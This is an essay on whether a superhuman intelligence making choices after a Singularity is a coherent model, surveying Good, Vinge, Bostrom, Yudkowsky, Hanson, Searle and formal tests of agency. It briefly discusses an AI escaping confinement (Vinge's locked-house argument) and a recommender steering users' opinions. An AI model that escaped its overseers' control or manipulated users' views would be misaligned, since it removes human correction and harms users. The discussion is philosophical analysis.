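# Is a superhuman intelligence making choices after a Singularity a coherent model of the future?

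## What does it mean for a Singularity to contain an intelligence that makes choices?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and the familiar course of history ends. Mathematicians discussed something like it in the 1950s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, began lecturing on it under that name in the 1980s. It has since become a standard topic in writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future.

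People who take the idea of a Singularity seriously disagree about what would decide events after it. Many expect the choices of a superhuman intelligence to determine what the world becomes. By this they mean an artificial or enhanced mind clearly more capable than the ablest humans. Others picture growth, selection and competition shaping the world without anyone in control. The first view is more familiar, and it combines several claims, not all of which were asserted by the writers who started the discussion.

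### Good's machine and Vinge's Singularity

Later writers tend to quote the definition given by the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people do, and those machines would design better ones again. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

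The definition covers only the machine's abilities, and Good seems to have regarded its aims as a separate and open matter. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that even an egotistical machine need not halt the process, because it could keep its job and upgrade itself bit by bit. He expected the machine to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does, and that might well leave it with something like aims. But this is a forecast about engineering, and a machine that learned some other way would still meet the definition. Good was also unsure whether the machine would benefit people. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much,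 one "megakeynes", but noted that the value could be negative.

Vinge went further. At a 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He would be surprised, he wrote, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could come about:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
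- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

These routes lead to different kinds of things. An AI program might at least be a single mind with purposes of its own. A person with a very good computer interface is already a mind, with ordinary human wants, and there would presumably be many such people. Vinge thought the Internet, as a joint tool of humans and machines, might bring on the Singularity sooner than any other project he could name, and he took the anarchy of its growth as evidence of its potential. But it is not obvious that such a network would choose anything.

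Still, Vinge insisted that the Singularity required superhuman intelligence of some sort. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He contrasted his view with a remark by John von Neumann, reported by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" in history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind.

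Vinge explained his focus on minds with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection solves problems through trial and error in the world, so it can go no faster than events there unfold. People can run "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

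### Which version has a mind in it?

By the late 1990s the word "Singularity" covered so many ideas that the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify one of them, Vinge's. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and in September 1998 the argument moved for two weeks to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

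One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who separated three things that people were calling "the singularity". Verticality is technological development becoming extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of intelligence beyond the human level. Unpredictability is a point past which people can foresee almost nothing. Bostrom stressed that this last claim is strong, because it means that nobody could have such knowledge, not just that nobody has it yet. In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had objected that defining a Singularity by failed prediction makes it relative to the observer. It would not occur for somebody who found a meaningful prediction to make, even if computing power were exploding around them.

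Suppose that superhuman minds arrive and change becomes very fast, but some of what follows is foreseeable. Bostrom thought that whether to call this a Singularity was a purely verbal question, though worth settling so that people do not talk past one another. If the word means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, this is a Singularity, and the definition leaves open whether anyone can predict such a mind's choices.

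Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made a distinction similar to Bostrom's, but between theories instead of properties. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a manifesto for people who want to bring the Singularity about, Yudkowsky accepted supporters who defined the event by either greater-than-human intelligence or accelerating progress. But in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he found it "very annoying" when people mixed the theories together. He described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

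| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim | Superhuman mind in the core claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | No |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Human brains produced all progress so far; technology will soon improve on them, and the future will differ in kind | Only an equal could know what a superhuman intelligence would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Yes |
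| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology; once technology produces smarter minds, the loop closes | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size on average, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Yes |

The core claim of Accelerating Change does not depend on superhuman AI, though it can include such an AI as a milestone that the curve reaches at some date. The other two schools depend entirely on superhuman AI.

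Even so, a definition of the Singularity can include a mind without including one that makes choices. Event Horizon comes closest to including a chooser, because its strong claim concerns what a superhuman intelligence "would do", which presupposes something that acts. The core claim of Intelligence Explosion requires only that intelligence contribute to making more intelligence. Yudkowsky's illustration does include choosers, since he bet that people with brain-computer interfaces would use their better minds to design the next generation of interfaces. But the definition does not specify whether the loop must include someone who wants the next improvement.

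### Four claims in one

So the statement that a superhuman intelligence makes the choices after a Singularity comes to at least this much:

1. A superhuman intelligence exists.
2. It is an agent, that is, a system that selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them.
3. Its choices, more than other forces, settle what happens.
4. It is unified enough for "it" to be the right word.

The claims partly depend on one another. All the others require a superhuman intelligence to exist, and decisive influence also requires agency, because only an agent makes choices. But superhuman intelligence could exist without agency, without decisive influence, or without unity.

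Most of the public argument is about **existence**, and Vinge described how it might fail. At a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation held in 1992, most participants expected computer hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. In that case, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Engineers would then have very powerful machines that they could not improve further, in a golden age that was also an end of progress. This possibility matters less to the question of who chooses after a Singularity, because no Singularity would happen in that future.

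How superhuman the mind is does matter. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed weakly superhuman, and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, might never reach a single human insight. A forecast that is sensible for a sped-up human mind may be worthless for a strongly superhuman one.

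**Agency** is the assumption writers most often leave unstated. In theory, a machine could surpass every human at every intellectual task, answer whatever questions people put to it, and otherwise do nothing. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed something close to this: people would confine superhuman devices so that they could examine and use the results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, Vinge argued, you would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set you free.

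That argument is persuasive about a prisoner who wants to get out. Good's definition doesn't include a desire to escape, and Vinge did not argue that the machine would have one. He introduced the desire by using a human being as his example. Vinge also argued against building rules into the machine. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, so human competition would favour versions without them. This second argument doesn't depend on the machine wanting anything, but it does depend on competition among people, so if it supports either picture, it supports the rival one.

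One way to test whether an agent has **decisive influence** is to imagine it choosing differently while everything else stays the same. If the world would end up in much the same place, the choice settled little, however intelligent the agent was. Good jokingly remarks that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent, since a whale's brain has, on one count, about three times as many neurons as a human one. Even if they were, people still hunted them for their oil, and it is hard to name anything in modern history that depended on what a whale decided. An argument that an agent will determine what happens therefore has to show more than that it can think better than everybody else. An agent in a close race with others may also lack decisive influence, because it may have only one move that does not lose. It still chooses, in a sense, but anyone who understood the race could predict what happens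 next without knowing anything about the agent's character.

**Unity** is the least discussed of the four and perhaps the hardest to define exactly. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind", AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's phrase for a mind made of many simpler parts, though Vinge expected some of the parts to be very competent. In the 1998 debate, when asked in effect to place a bet, he ranked a very sudden takeoff with "fine-grained distribution" first. This does not necessarily rule out an intelligence that makes choices. If Minsky was right, human minds are also societies, and people still make choices. The difficulty arises when the parts conflict and produce an outcome that they did not select, either individually or together.

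### The picture with a chooser and the picture without

Together, the four claims form a definite picture, which Bostrom's 1998 comment states plainly. The superintelligences that govern the world after the Singularity will have some set of values, and their technology will give them a great ability to make the world conform to those values. So anyone who wants to know what the world will look like should ask what those values are. Bostrom thought it implausible that anyone would build a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, but he saw nothing implausible in the superintelligence itself, which would produce a universe of park benches.

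The rival picture allows for superhuman minds but has no chooser at the top. Natural selection produced wings although nothing wanted them, and markets push firms towards lower costs although no official has decided that costs should fall. Such processes move the world in a definite direction, but nothing in them represents that direction and selects it. Vinge describes the arrival of the Singularity in this way. He argues that every advance in automation brings so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first, and that progress would continue even if all the world's governments were in deadly fear of the result. It is not clear why this pressure should stop once the competitors become superhuman. They would still have rivals, and those that grew slowly, or spent their resources on something other than growth, would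 lose ground. Even if such a world were full of brilliant agents making choices, an observer would learn more about its future by asking what spreads than by asking what anybody wants. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the 1998 debate, thought that much of this had already happened. He noted that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that Silicon Valley companies form, dissolve and recombine into structures that achieve more than any one mind can grasp.

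Writers easily switch between the two pictures. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky argues that the Singularity would affect all humans alike because the forces involved would dwarf the differences between them. He compares those forces both to a tidal wave washing across a pond, which involves no choice, and to "a billionaire buying a pair of shoes", which does.

### What a coherent model has to do

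A model of the future is coherent, in the sense that matters here, if it contains no contradiction and rules some outcomes out.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, Yudkowsky complained that the strong claims of his three schools tend to conflict. Any one of them might be right, but they can't all be. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099 assumes that the new minds will leave the trend alone, which the strong form of Intelligence Explosion denies. They also assume that a human can foresee what such minds will bring about, which the strong form of Event Horizon denies.

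A view of the Singularity can easily avoid contradiction by committing to very little. Under questioning in 1998, Vinge reduced his view to two statements: superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise if technical progress continues for some years, and progress under it would be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress. He added that this left the form of the post-human environment entirely unrestricted. Hanson replied that "singularity" then seemed to mean just that big changes will come when superhumans do. Vinge's two statements are consistent, and they exclude only a world in which superhuman minds exist and progress stays as easy to follow as ever. That is a thin model of the future, and Hanson's impatience seems fair. Bostrom's picture excludes much more, such as a universe of libraries if the superintelligence values park benches.

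Coherence here is a property of the model. Decision theorists also call an agent's preferences coherent when they do not conflict with one another. Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would be incoherent in this sense, but a model that describes an agent with such preferences could still be coherent.

A coherent model may also be false. Ptolemy's astronomy gave each planet a definite position on any given night and ruled out all others, but it wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the heavens. The picture of a superhuman mind choosing the future could pass both tests of coherence and still be false, for instance if there turn out to be thousands of such minds with little freedom to choose. The rival picture might pass too, and then we could not use consistency to choose between them.

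## How does an agent that chooses differ from a process that only has results?

If a superhuman mind is to choose the future, choosing must be more than having results. A river has results when it cuts a valley and reaches the sea. An engineer who digs a canal to bring water to a town has results too, but most people would say that only the engineer chose them. The difference is hard to explain because the engineer's brain obeys the same physics as the water.

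Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for this difference. The tests agree about the river and the engineer but disagree about cases in between, such as thermostats, natural selection and markets. These cases matter most here because a Singularity without a chooser would consist of processes like them.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes different ways of predicting what a thing will do. You can predict where a stone will land from its speed and the pull of gravity, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. A shopper is easier to predict if you suppose that she wants milk and believes the corner shop sells it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will do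 whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. If such predictions reliably succeed, Dennett is willing to say that the thing has beliefs and desires.

But the procedure works to some degree on nearly everything. If we assume that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we correctly predict that it will land. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out that the goal alone doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. They therefore compare the goal-based description with a mechanical one and calculate which accounts better for the behaviour.

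In their set-up, a system receives an input at each moment and returns an output. A *device* is a rule that goes straight from past inputs and outputs to the probability of the next output. An *agent* is a utility function, which scores outcomes, together with the supposition that the system usually takes whichever action leads to the best score. Let D be the probability that devices, averaged over all the rules under consideration, give to the observed behaviour, and let G be the corresponding figure for agents. If the observer starts out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

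P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

In the most general version, a description n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n in the average, so each extra bit halves the weight.

The researchers tried the calculation on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled a device as something that reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, and an agent as something that mostly heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. The agent description was still favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a purely reactive rule explained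 the triangle's path even less well.

A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another was harder to classify. The agent description fitted its path much better if the researchers allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, but the device description fitted far better if they allowed only for agents with a single fixed goal. So the better description of the same path depended on what the observer assumed about agents.

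Orseau and colleagues also acknowledge a technical difficulty. Anybody can turn an agent into a device by attaching its goal to one general program that works out the best action for any goal. The resulting mechanical description is longer than the original only by the length of that program, so it trails by no more than a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. The researchers suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute, but then everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest penalising agents a little too.

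*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes this worry further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement would show only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but less damaging than it sounds. How well a model fits depends on what it is for, just as a map that is good for driving may be poor for finding oil, but once the purpose is settled, the quality of the fit is not a matter of opinion.

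### Two kinds of optimiser

Natural selection is a harder case than a stone because it makes things that look planned. In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Yudkowsky treated selection and human intelligence as examples of an *optimisation process*. An optimisation process is anything that pushes the world into a small region of the possible outcomes.

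Yudkowsky proposed a rough way to measure this elsewhere that year. You rank the possible outcomes by some standard and work out what fraction are at least as good as the actual one. If the fraction is one in 1,024, the process has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because that is the result of halving the possibilities ten times. Shaking a box of atoms will practically never produce a rabbit, so natural selection has exerted a great many bits, judged by what survives and reproduces. The standard can't be based on the outcome itself, because even a landslide would count as a strong optimiser if you ranked outcomes by how closely they resembled what happened.

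In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky distinguishes natural selection from minds by how they search, contrasting the "blindness" of selection with the "lookahead" of intelligent foresight. Vinge drew much the same contrast between trial and error in the world and trial runs in the head. He used it to explain why minds work faster, but the difference has other consequences too.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a new kind of wolf that burns 10 per cent more energy a day and hunts 20 per cent better. It will displace the old kind, and if rabbits are limited, the land may end up supporting fewer wolves. An agent that wanted plenty of wolves could have foreseen this, but nothing in natural selection represents the number of wolves, so the new kind spreads anyway.

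An agent that looks ahead can also accept losses now for a later gain. The engineer may dig for two years while her canal carries no water. Natural selection cannot favour half a wing because a whole wing would be useful later, so each stage usually has to benefit the organism that has it.

A mind can also work on its own methods, as when a person sets out to find a better way of learning things. Yudkowsky notes that when evolution produces a better amoeba, the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection stays the same. Some changes do alter the cycle, as sex did by adding mating and recombination, but they don't come from any attempt to improve it.

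### Acting for the sake of the effects

An observer may be unable to inspect a system's insides to see whether it looks ahead. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that relies on experiments instead. They begin with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged by results alone, the rock is perfect for stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would probably charge something else if its customers became more sensitive to price and it knew about the change. On this view, an agent is anything that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects.

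Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The mouse tries to go left or right. With probability 0.75 it moves the way it intended, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse moves the way it intended only a quarter of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will try to go left in order to slide right. It likes cheese as much as before, and the cheese is just as likely to be on the right, so the mouse behaves differently only because its actions now have different effects.

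To make this exact, the researchers give each variable in a causal model a companion, its *mechanism*, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes. For the mouse, the variables are its decision, its position and whether it gets the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the rest fixed and sees which others respond. A variable V counts as a decision, and a variable W as something it aims at, if:

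- V's mechanism responds to changes in W's mechanism even when W no longer affects anything else; and
- V's mechanism stops responding when V itself no longer affects anything.

The condition on W separates ends from means. If the mouse's position did not affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position is only a means. The condition on V ensures that the system responds for the sake of its effects, not for some unrelated reason.

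Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct decisions, goals and agents under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best possible way and that only decisions have mechanisms that pass both conditions. The second assumption comes close to assuming that the test works. Without such assumptions, the procedure can identify agents where there are none.

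The two formal tests can contradict each other. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network proposes moves in response to the board position and can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it. But Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy that no longer learns is in general not an agent. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the finished network would presumably keep taking territory, whereas a human player who heard about the new rule would stop. Kenton and colleagues attribute the agency to the training process, because it would have produced a different network under different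 rules.

A finished network would still pass if it could read a notice about the new rules and play accordingly, which is also why people pass.

The adaptation test seems the better guide to what a system would do in unfamiliar conditions, which would presumably be common after the Singularity. It also works for systems under outside constraints, such as a person tied to a chair, who behaves much like a sack of flour on a chair. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that observed behaviour is an inadequate guide because such constraints may stop a system from doing what it otherwise could.

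### The tests applied to five cases

The researchers discuss thermostats and people. The other rows of this table apply their tests to new cases, and some entries are debatable.

| System | Do goals predict it better than mechanism does? | Does it look ahead? | Would it act differently if its effects were different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | About equally well | No | Not by itself; yes, together with its designers |
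| Natural selection | Often, for the traits of organisms; not for the fate of populations | No | Yes, over generations |
| Market | Sometimes | Only through the traders in it | Depends on how much detail the model includes |
| Human planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Damming a river changes the water levels but not the rule that water runs to the lowest neighbouring point. The water backs up and flows another way round, and someone whose model left out the levels might mistake this for an agent adapting. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model contains. Describing the river as "wanting" to reach the sea also fails, because some rivers run into closed basins and evaporate there.

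The thermostat is the standard borderline case. Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short, so comparing descriptions does not clearly settle whether it is an agent. The adaptation test gives a clearer answer. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent.

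Recent writers mostly don't count a thermostat as an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes it because it only compares the temperature with a fixed setting and never appraises what the situation means. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word "agency" for deliberation that uses a model of the world, while allowing that other fields may need other concepts. Much of this dispute is about a word, but the point about the designers also applies to AI. If a powerful system changes course only when its developers retrain it, then by this test the agent is the developers and the system together, and a forecast based only on the system's goals would leave out the developers.

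**Natural selection** gets the most conflicting results from the tests. If thick fur stopped keeping animals warm, it would become rarer over many generations because its effects had changed, which is what the adaptation test requires. Kenton and colleagues allow their mouse to learn about the ice through repeated trials, and a population of animals adapts in much the same way. They also count the training of an AI system as an agent, so it is hard to see why natural selection, which also works by trial and error, should not qualify. Excluding it by assumption would not explain anything. The intentional stance gives a mixed result. Supposing that an eye is *for* something helps a biologist predict a good deal about eyes, but supposing that selection wants wolves to flourish leads to wrong predictions about wolf numbers. Selection plainly fails the lookahead test.

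For a **market**, the result of the adaptation test depends on how detailed the model is. If the model has a separate variable for each firm's price, the test finds many agents, each seeking its own profit. If it has only the market price, the test may find a single decision, since the price would settle elsewhere if customers responded to it differently. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program that is two agents in a detailed model (an actor that picks the actions and a critic that scores them) and one agent in a coarser model, and they regard both models as accurate. A market is harder to treat as one agent because it is unclear what that agent would be seeking. It would hardly be profit, since competition pushes profit down. Yudkowsky recalls hearing that either Warren Buffett or Charles Munger, both investors, hated news of technical improvements in certain industries. Each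 firm chooses to buy the new machinery because it has to keep up, but the customers get all the benefit, a result none of the firms chose.

Market prices reflect what traders expect, so markets involve some foresight, unlike natural selection. Still, no part of the market compares whole futures and selects one.

The **human planner** passes every test. If you tell an engineer that her canal will end in a sinkhole, she will change the route before digging starts, even if no earlier canal has failed. She may also abandon the canal and build a reservoir, but an observer who allows for changes of mind will still predict her actions better by considering her goals.

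The first picture of the Singularity needs an agent that selects actions because of the outcomes it expects. These cases suggest that this takes both adaptation and lookahead. The agent's behaviour must depend on what its actions would bring about, and it must use some representation of those outcomes to choose before they happen. Natural selection adapts but does not look ahead. The difference matters for forecasting because a planner with a good enough model can steer clear of an unprecedented catastrophe, while a process that learns only from what has already happened cannot.

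### Is a superintelligence an agent by definition?

Some definitions of intelligence would make these tests unnecessary. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) says informally that intelligence "measures an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) defines it as an agent's capacity to optimise the world efficiently, across many domains, according to the agent's preferences.

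Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition requires efficiency, which counts against a process like natural selection that hits its targets only by using enormous amounts of time and material. It also requires success in many domains, which rules out a spider that builds excellent webs and nothing else. Preferences provide the standard for ranking outcomes, so nobody has to invent one afterwards. The definition doesn't require any resemblance to a human being, which makes it useful for discussing machines.

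Either definition makes agency part of superintelligence, but a definition can't show that the machines people build will be agents. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual task but preferred nothing would meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and fail Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition. It would still affect the world, whatever it was called. On Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, any superintelligence would be an agent, and the open question is whether anybody will build one.

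Drexler has argued that progress need not go that way. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes AI services that together reach a superintelligent level and can include the development of new services. Such services could provide agents as one type of product, but he does not regard agents as "a natural or necessary engine of progress". If he is right, the world could have all the capability that people associate with superintelligence while humans still set the goals.

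How much agency the definition implies also depends on what counts as a preference, so the definition does not settle the dispute about agency. If a system has preferences whenever we can predict it well by treating it as having beliefs and desires (the intentional stance), then AlphaGo's network has them, and arguably so does a thermostat. If preferences have to guide action through expectations, far fewer systems have them.

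### Would a machine's motives be real?

The philosopher John Searle thinks that no computer program could be an agent that chooses, however it behaved. He reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, singles out the review's claim that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

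Searle's reason is a distinction between features that exist whatever anybody thinks, such as human consciousness, and features that exist only relative to an observer. A summary for students, COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and puts out 4. Without a person to interpret it, the output has no significance, so strictly the computer has not computed anything by itself. Behind this stands Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese could follow a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produce perfect replies without understanding a word, and Searle holds that a computer running a program is in the same position. His case against a machine uprising then runs roughly as follows:

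1. A superintelligence would threaten people of its own accord only if it had a real motive to harm them.
2. Real motives require consciousness.
3. Running a program does not produce consciousness.
4. So a computer running a program, however capable, is not a threat of its own accord.

Levine adds in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that people could still misuse computers, as they can misuse fires and nuclear reactions.

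The functional reply needs only to deny the argument's first premise. A post on Oxford University Press's blog takes this approach, arguing that even if the Chinese room argument is sound, Searle's conclusion about a robot uprising does not follow. Searle grants that a computer may fly an aeroplane, drive a car or win at chess without being conscious, and that the lack of consciousness doesn't matter for such purposes. He thinks it is "important that the malicious motivation should be real" only in the case of a malicious superintelligence. But to fly an aeroplane, a computer has to select actions by their effects, and whatever enables it to do that without consciousness could also enable it to select actions with terrible effects. Predicting what happens requires only that the machine has the right causal organisation, so that it represents outcomes, ranks them and acts accordingly, even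 if Searle would rather call the ranking a pseudo-motive.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a content recommender. Some researchers had proposed that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build that model from data on how past users behaved, as they commonly do, then what the recommender shows people depends on how their opinions shift in response. By the adaptation test, it is influencing them in a goal-directed way. We can apply this test without knowing whether the recommender feels malice or anything else.

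Searle could answer that "represents" and "ranks" are also words that an observer applies. He would be partly right, since the formal tests depend on which variables the observer chooses. But once the variables are chosen, the results of the experiments do not depend on anyone's interpretation. Whether the recommender would show different articles if readers reacted differently is a matter of fact, just like whether the rock fits the pipe.

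Another answer might be that flexible planning does in fact require consciousness, so an unconscious machine would eventually hit a limit. This would be a serious objection, though a different one from Searle's. If it is right, unconscious machines will fail at some task and so will not be superhuman in the relevant sense. Otherwise, the lack of consciousness does not limit what a machine can do, so it would not protect anyone from a superhuman planner's plans.

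The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits Searle with drawing out real ambiguities in the concepts of subjectivity and mind, but complains that his review scarcely discusses Bostrom's actual ideas. The complaint seems fair as far as prediction goes, but Searle's point still matters for other questions. Whether a machine could deserve blame, or whether a future it arranged would contain anyone to enjoy it, may well depend on consciousness.

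### Does choosing need free will?

The tests of agency check whether a system would have acted differently if the effects of acting had been different. A completely deterministic machine can pass them. The mouse's best move can be calculated from its tastes and the state of the ice, and the mouse counts as an agent because its move would change if the result of that calculation changed. This sense of "could have done otherwise" differs from the one some philosophers apply to free will, who hold that a free person could have acted differently even with the entire past, including their own reasons, exactly the same.

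A Singularity in which a superhuman mind decides what happens needs only this second sort of choice. The stronger sort would not help much, since an agent that could go either way on exactly the same reasons would be harder to forecast and no more in control of the result. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* observes that accounts of free will compatible with natural science typically presuppose an agent who deliberates, and then consider what else freedom and responsibility require. The town gets its water because the canal engineer compared the routes, whether or not she has free will in the stronger sense.

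## Can a model of the future include choices we could not predict?

Someone who knows nothing about canals cannot say which route an engineer will choose, but they could learn enough to follow her reasons. A superhuman mind might have reasons that no human could follow, however long they studied. So anyone who doubts that such a mind belongs in a forecast can argue like this:

1. A model of the future has to rule some outcomes out.
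2. In this model, what happens depends on what a superhuman mind chooses.
3. To know anything about what it will bring about, a person would have to think as well as it does.
4. Nobody can.
5. So the model rules nothing out.

The objection is that the model is empty, not that it contradicts itself. It would predict that a superhuman intelligence will make choices, but give no information about what those choices will be.

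Many contributors to the 1998 debate that Hanson organised took up part of this argument. Vinge noticed that his earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine to match the human mind, while these critics mostly objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, Vinge describes science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". Their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do, but their most diligent extrapolations kept ending in something they could not know. The word "singularity" suited this experience. Vinge explained in 1998 that he took it by analogy from general relativity, where it suggests a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He did not mean that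 anything would become infinite.

That is a modest claim, because people can often replace a model that fails. But Vinge had also said that things beyond the Singularity were "completely unknowable", and compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people.

Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, had already criticized such talk, and both Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick quoted him. Sandberg distinguished three ideas of a singularity: a transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable; an inflexion point, where the curve of progress starts to flatten; and a wall past which events become too strange to follow. He thought the transcension was the most dangerous idea because it overwhelms people. Discussions of it often end with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the post-Singularity world, which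 stops inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does for believers.

Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for analysing what comes after the Singularity. Vinge didn't rebuke anyone, but he replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition is slow, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". Speculation can only be a matter of life and death if some guesses are better than others. He also retreated to his milder claim, that progress would become harder to understand, and admitted that he had no "killer argument" for the strong version, though his intuition still favoured it.

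In *Singularity*, Vinge's main critic, Hanson (1998), found it hard to object much to the milder version, "qualitatively less understandable". He wrote that Vinge apparently did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson disputed the timing instead. He said most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly imagine what our descendants will become if they keep improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that something like this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

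A future that is unpredictable now may become predictable later, because observers can change too. Damien Sullivan argued that progress bewilders people who stand still, such as hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society, and he saw no reason why the people causing the Singularity should be unable to follow it. In the mailing-list exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Michael Lorrey went further and called the Singularity a horizon that recedes as people become cleverer, so that nobody ever reaches it. Vinge replied that a horizon suggests that the same person makes the whole journey. His example was a four-cell embryo that becomes a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong. Lorrey's point also gives little help to people who have to decide now whether to build a superhuman mind, because they can't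 use predictions that only their enhanced successors will be able to make.

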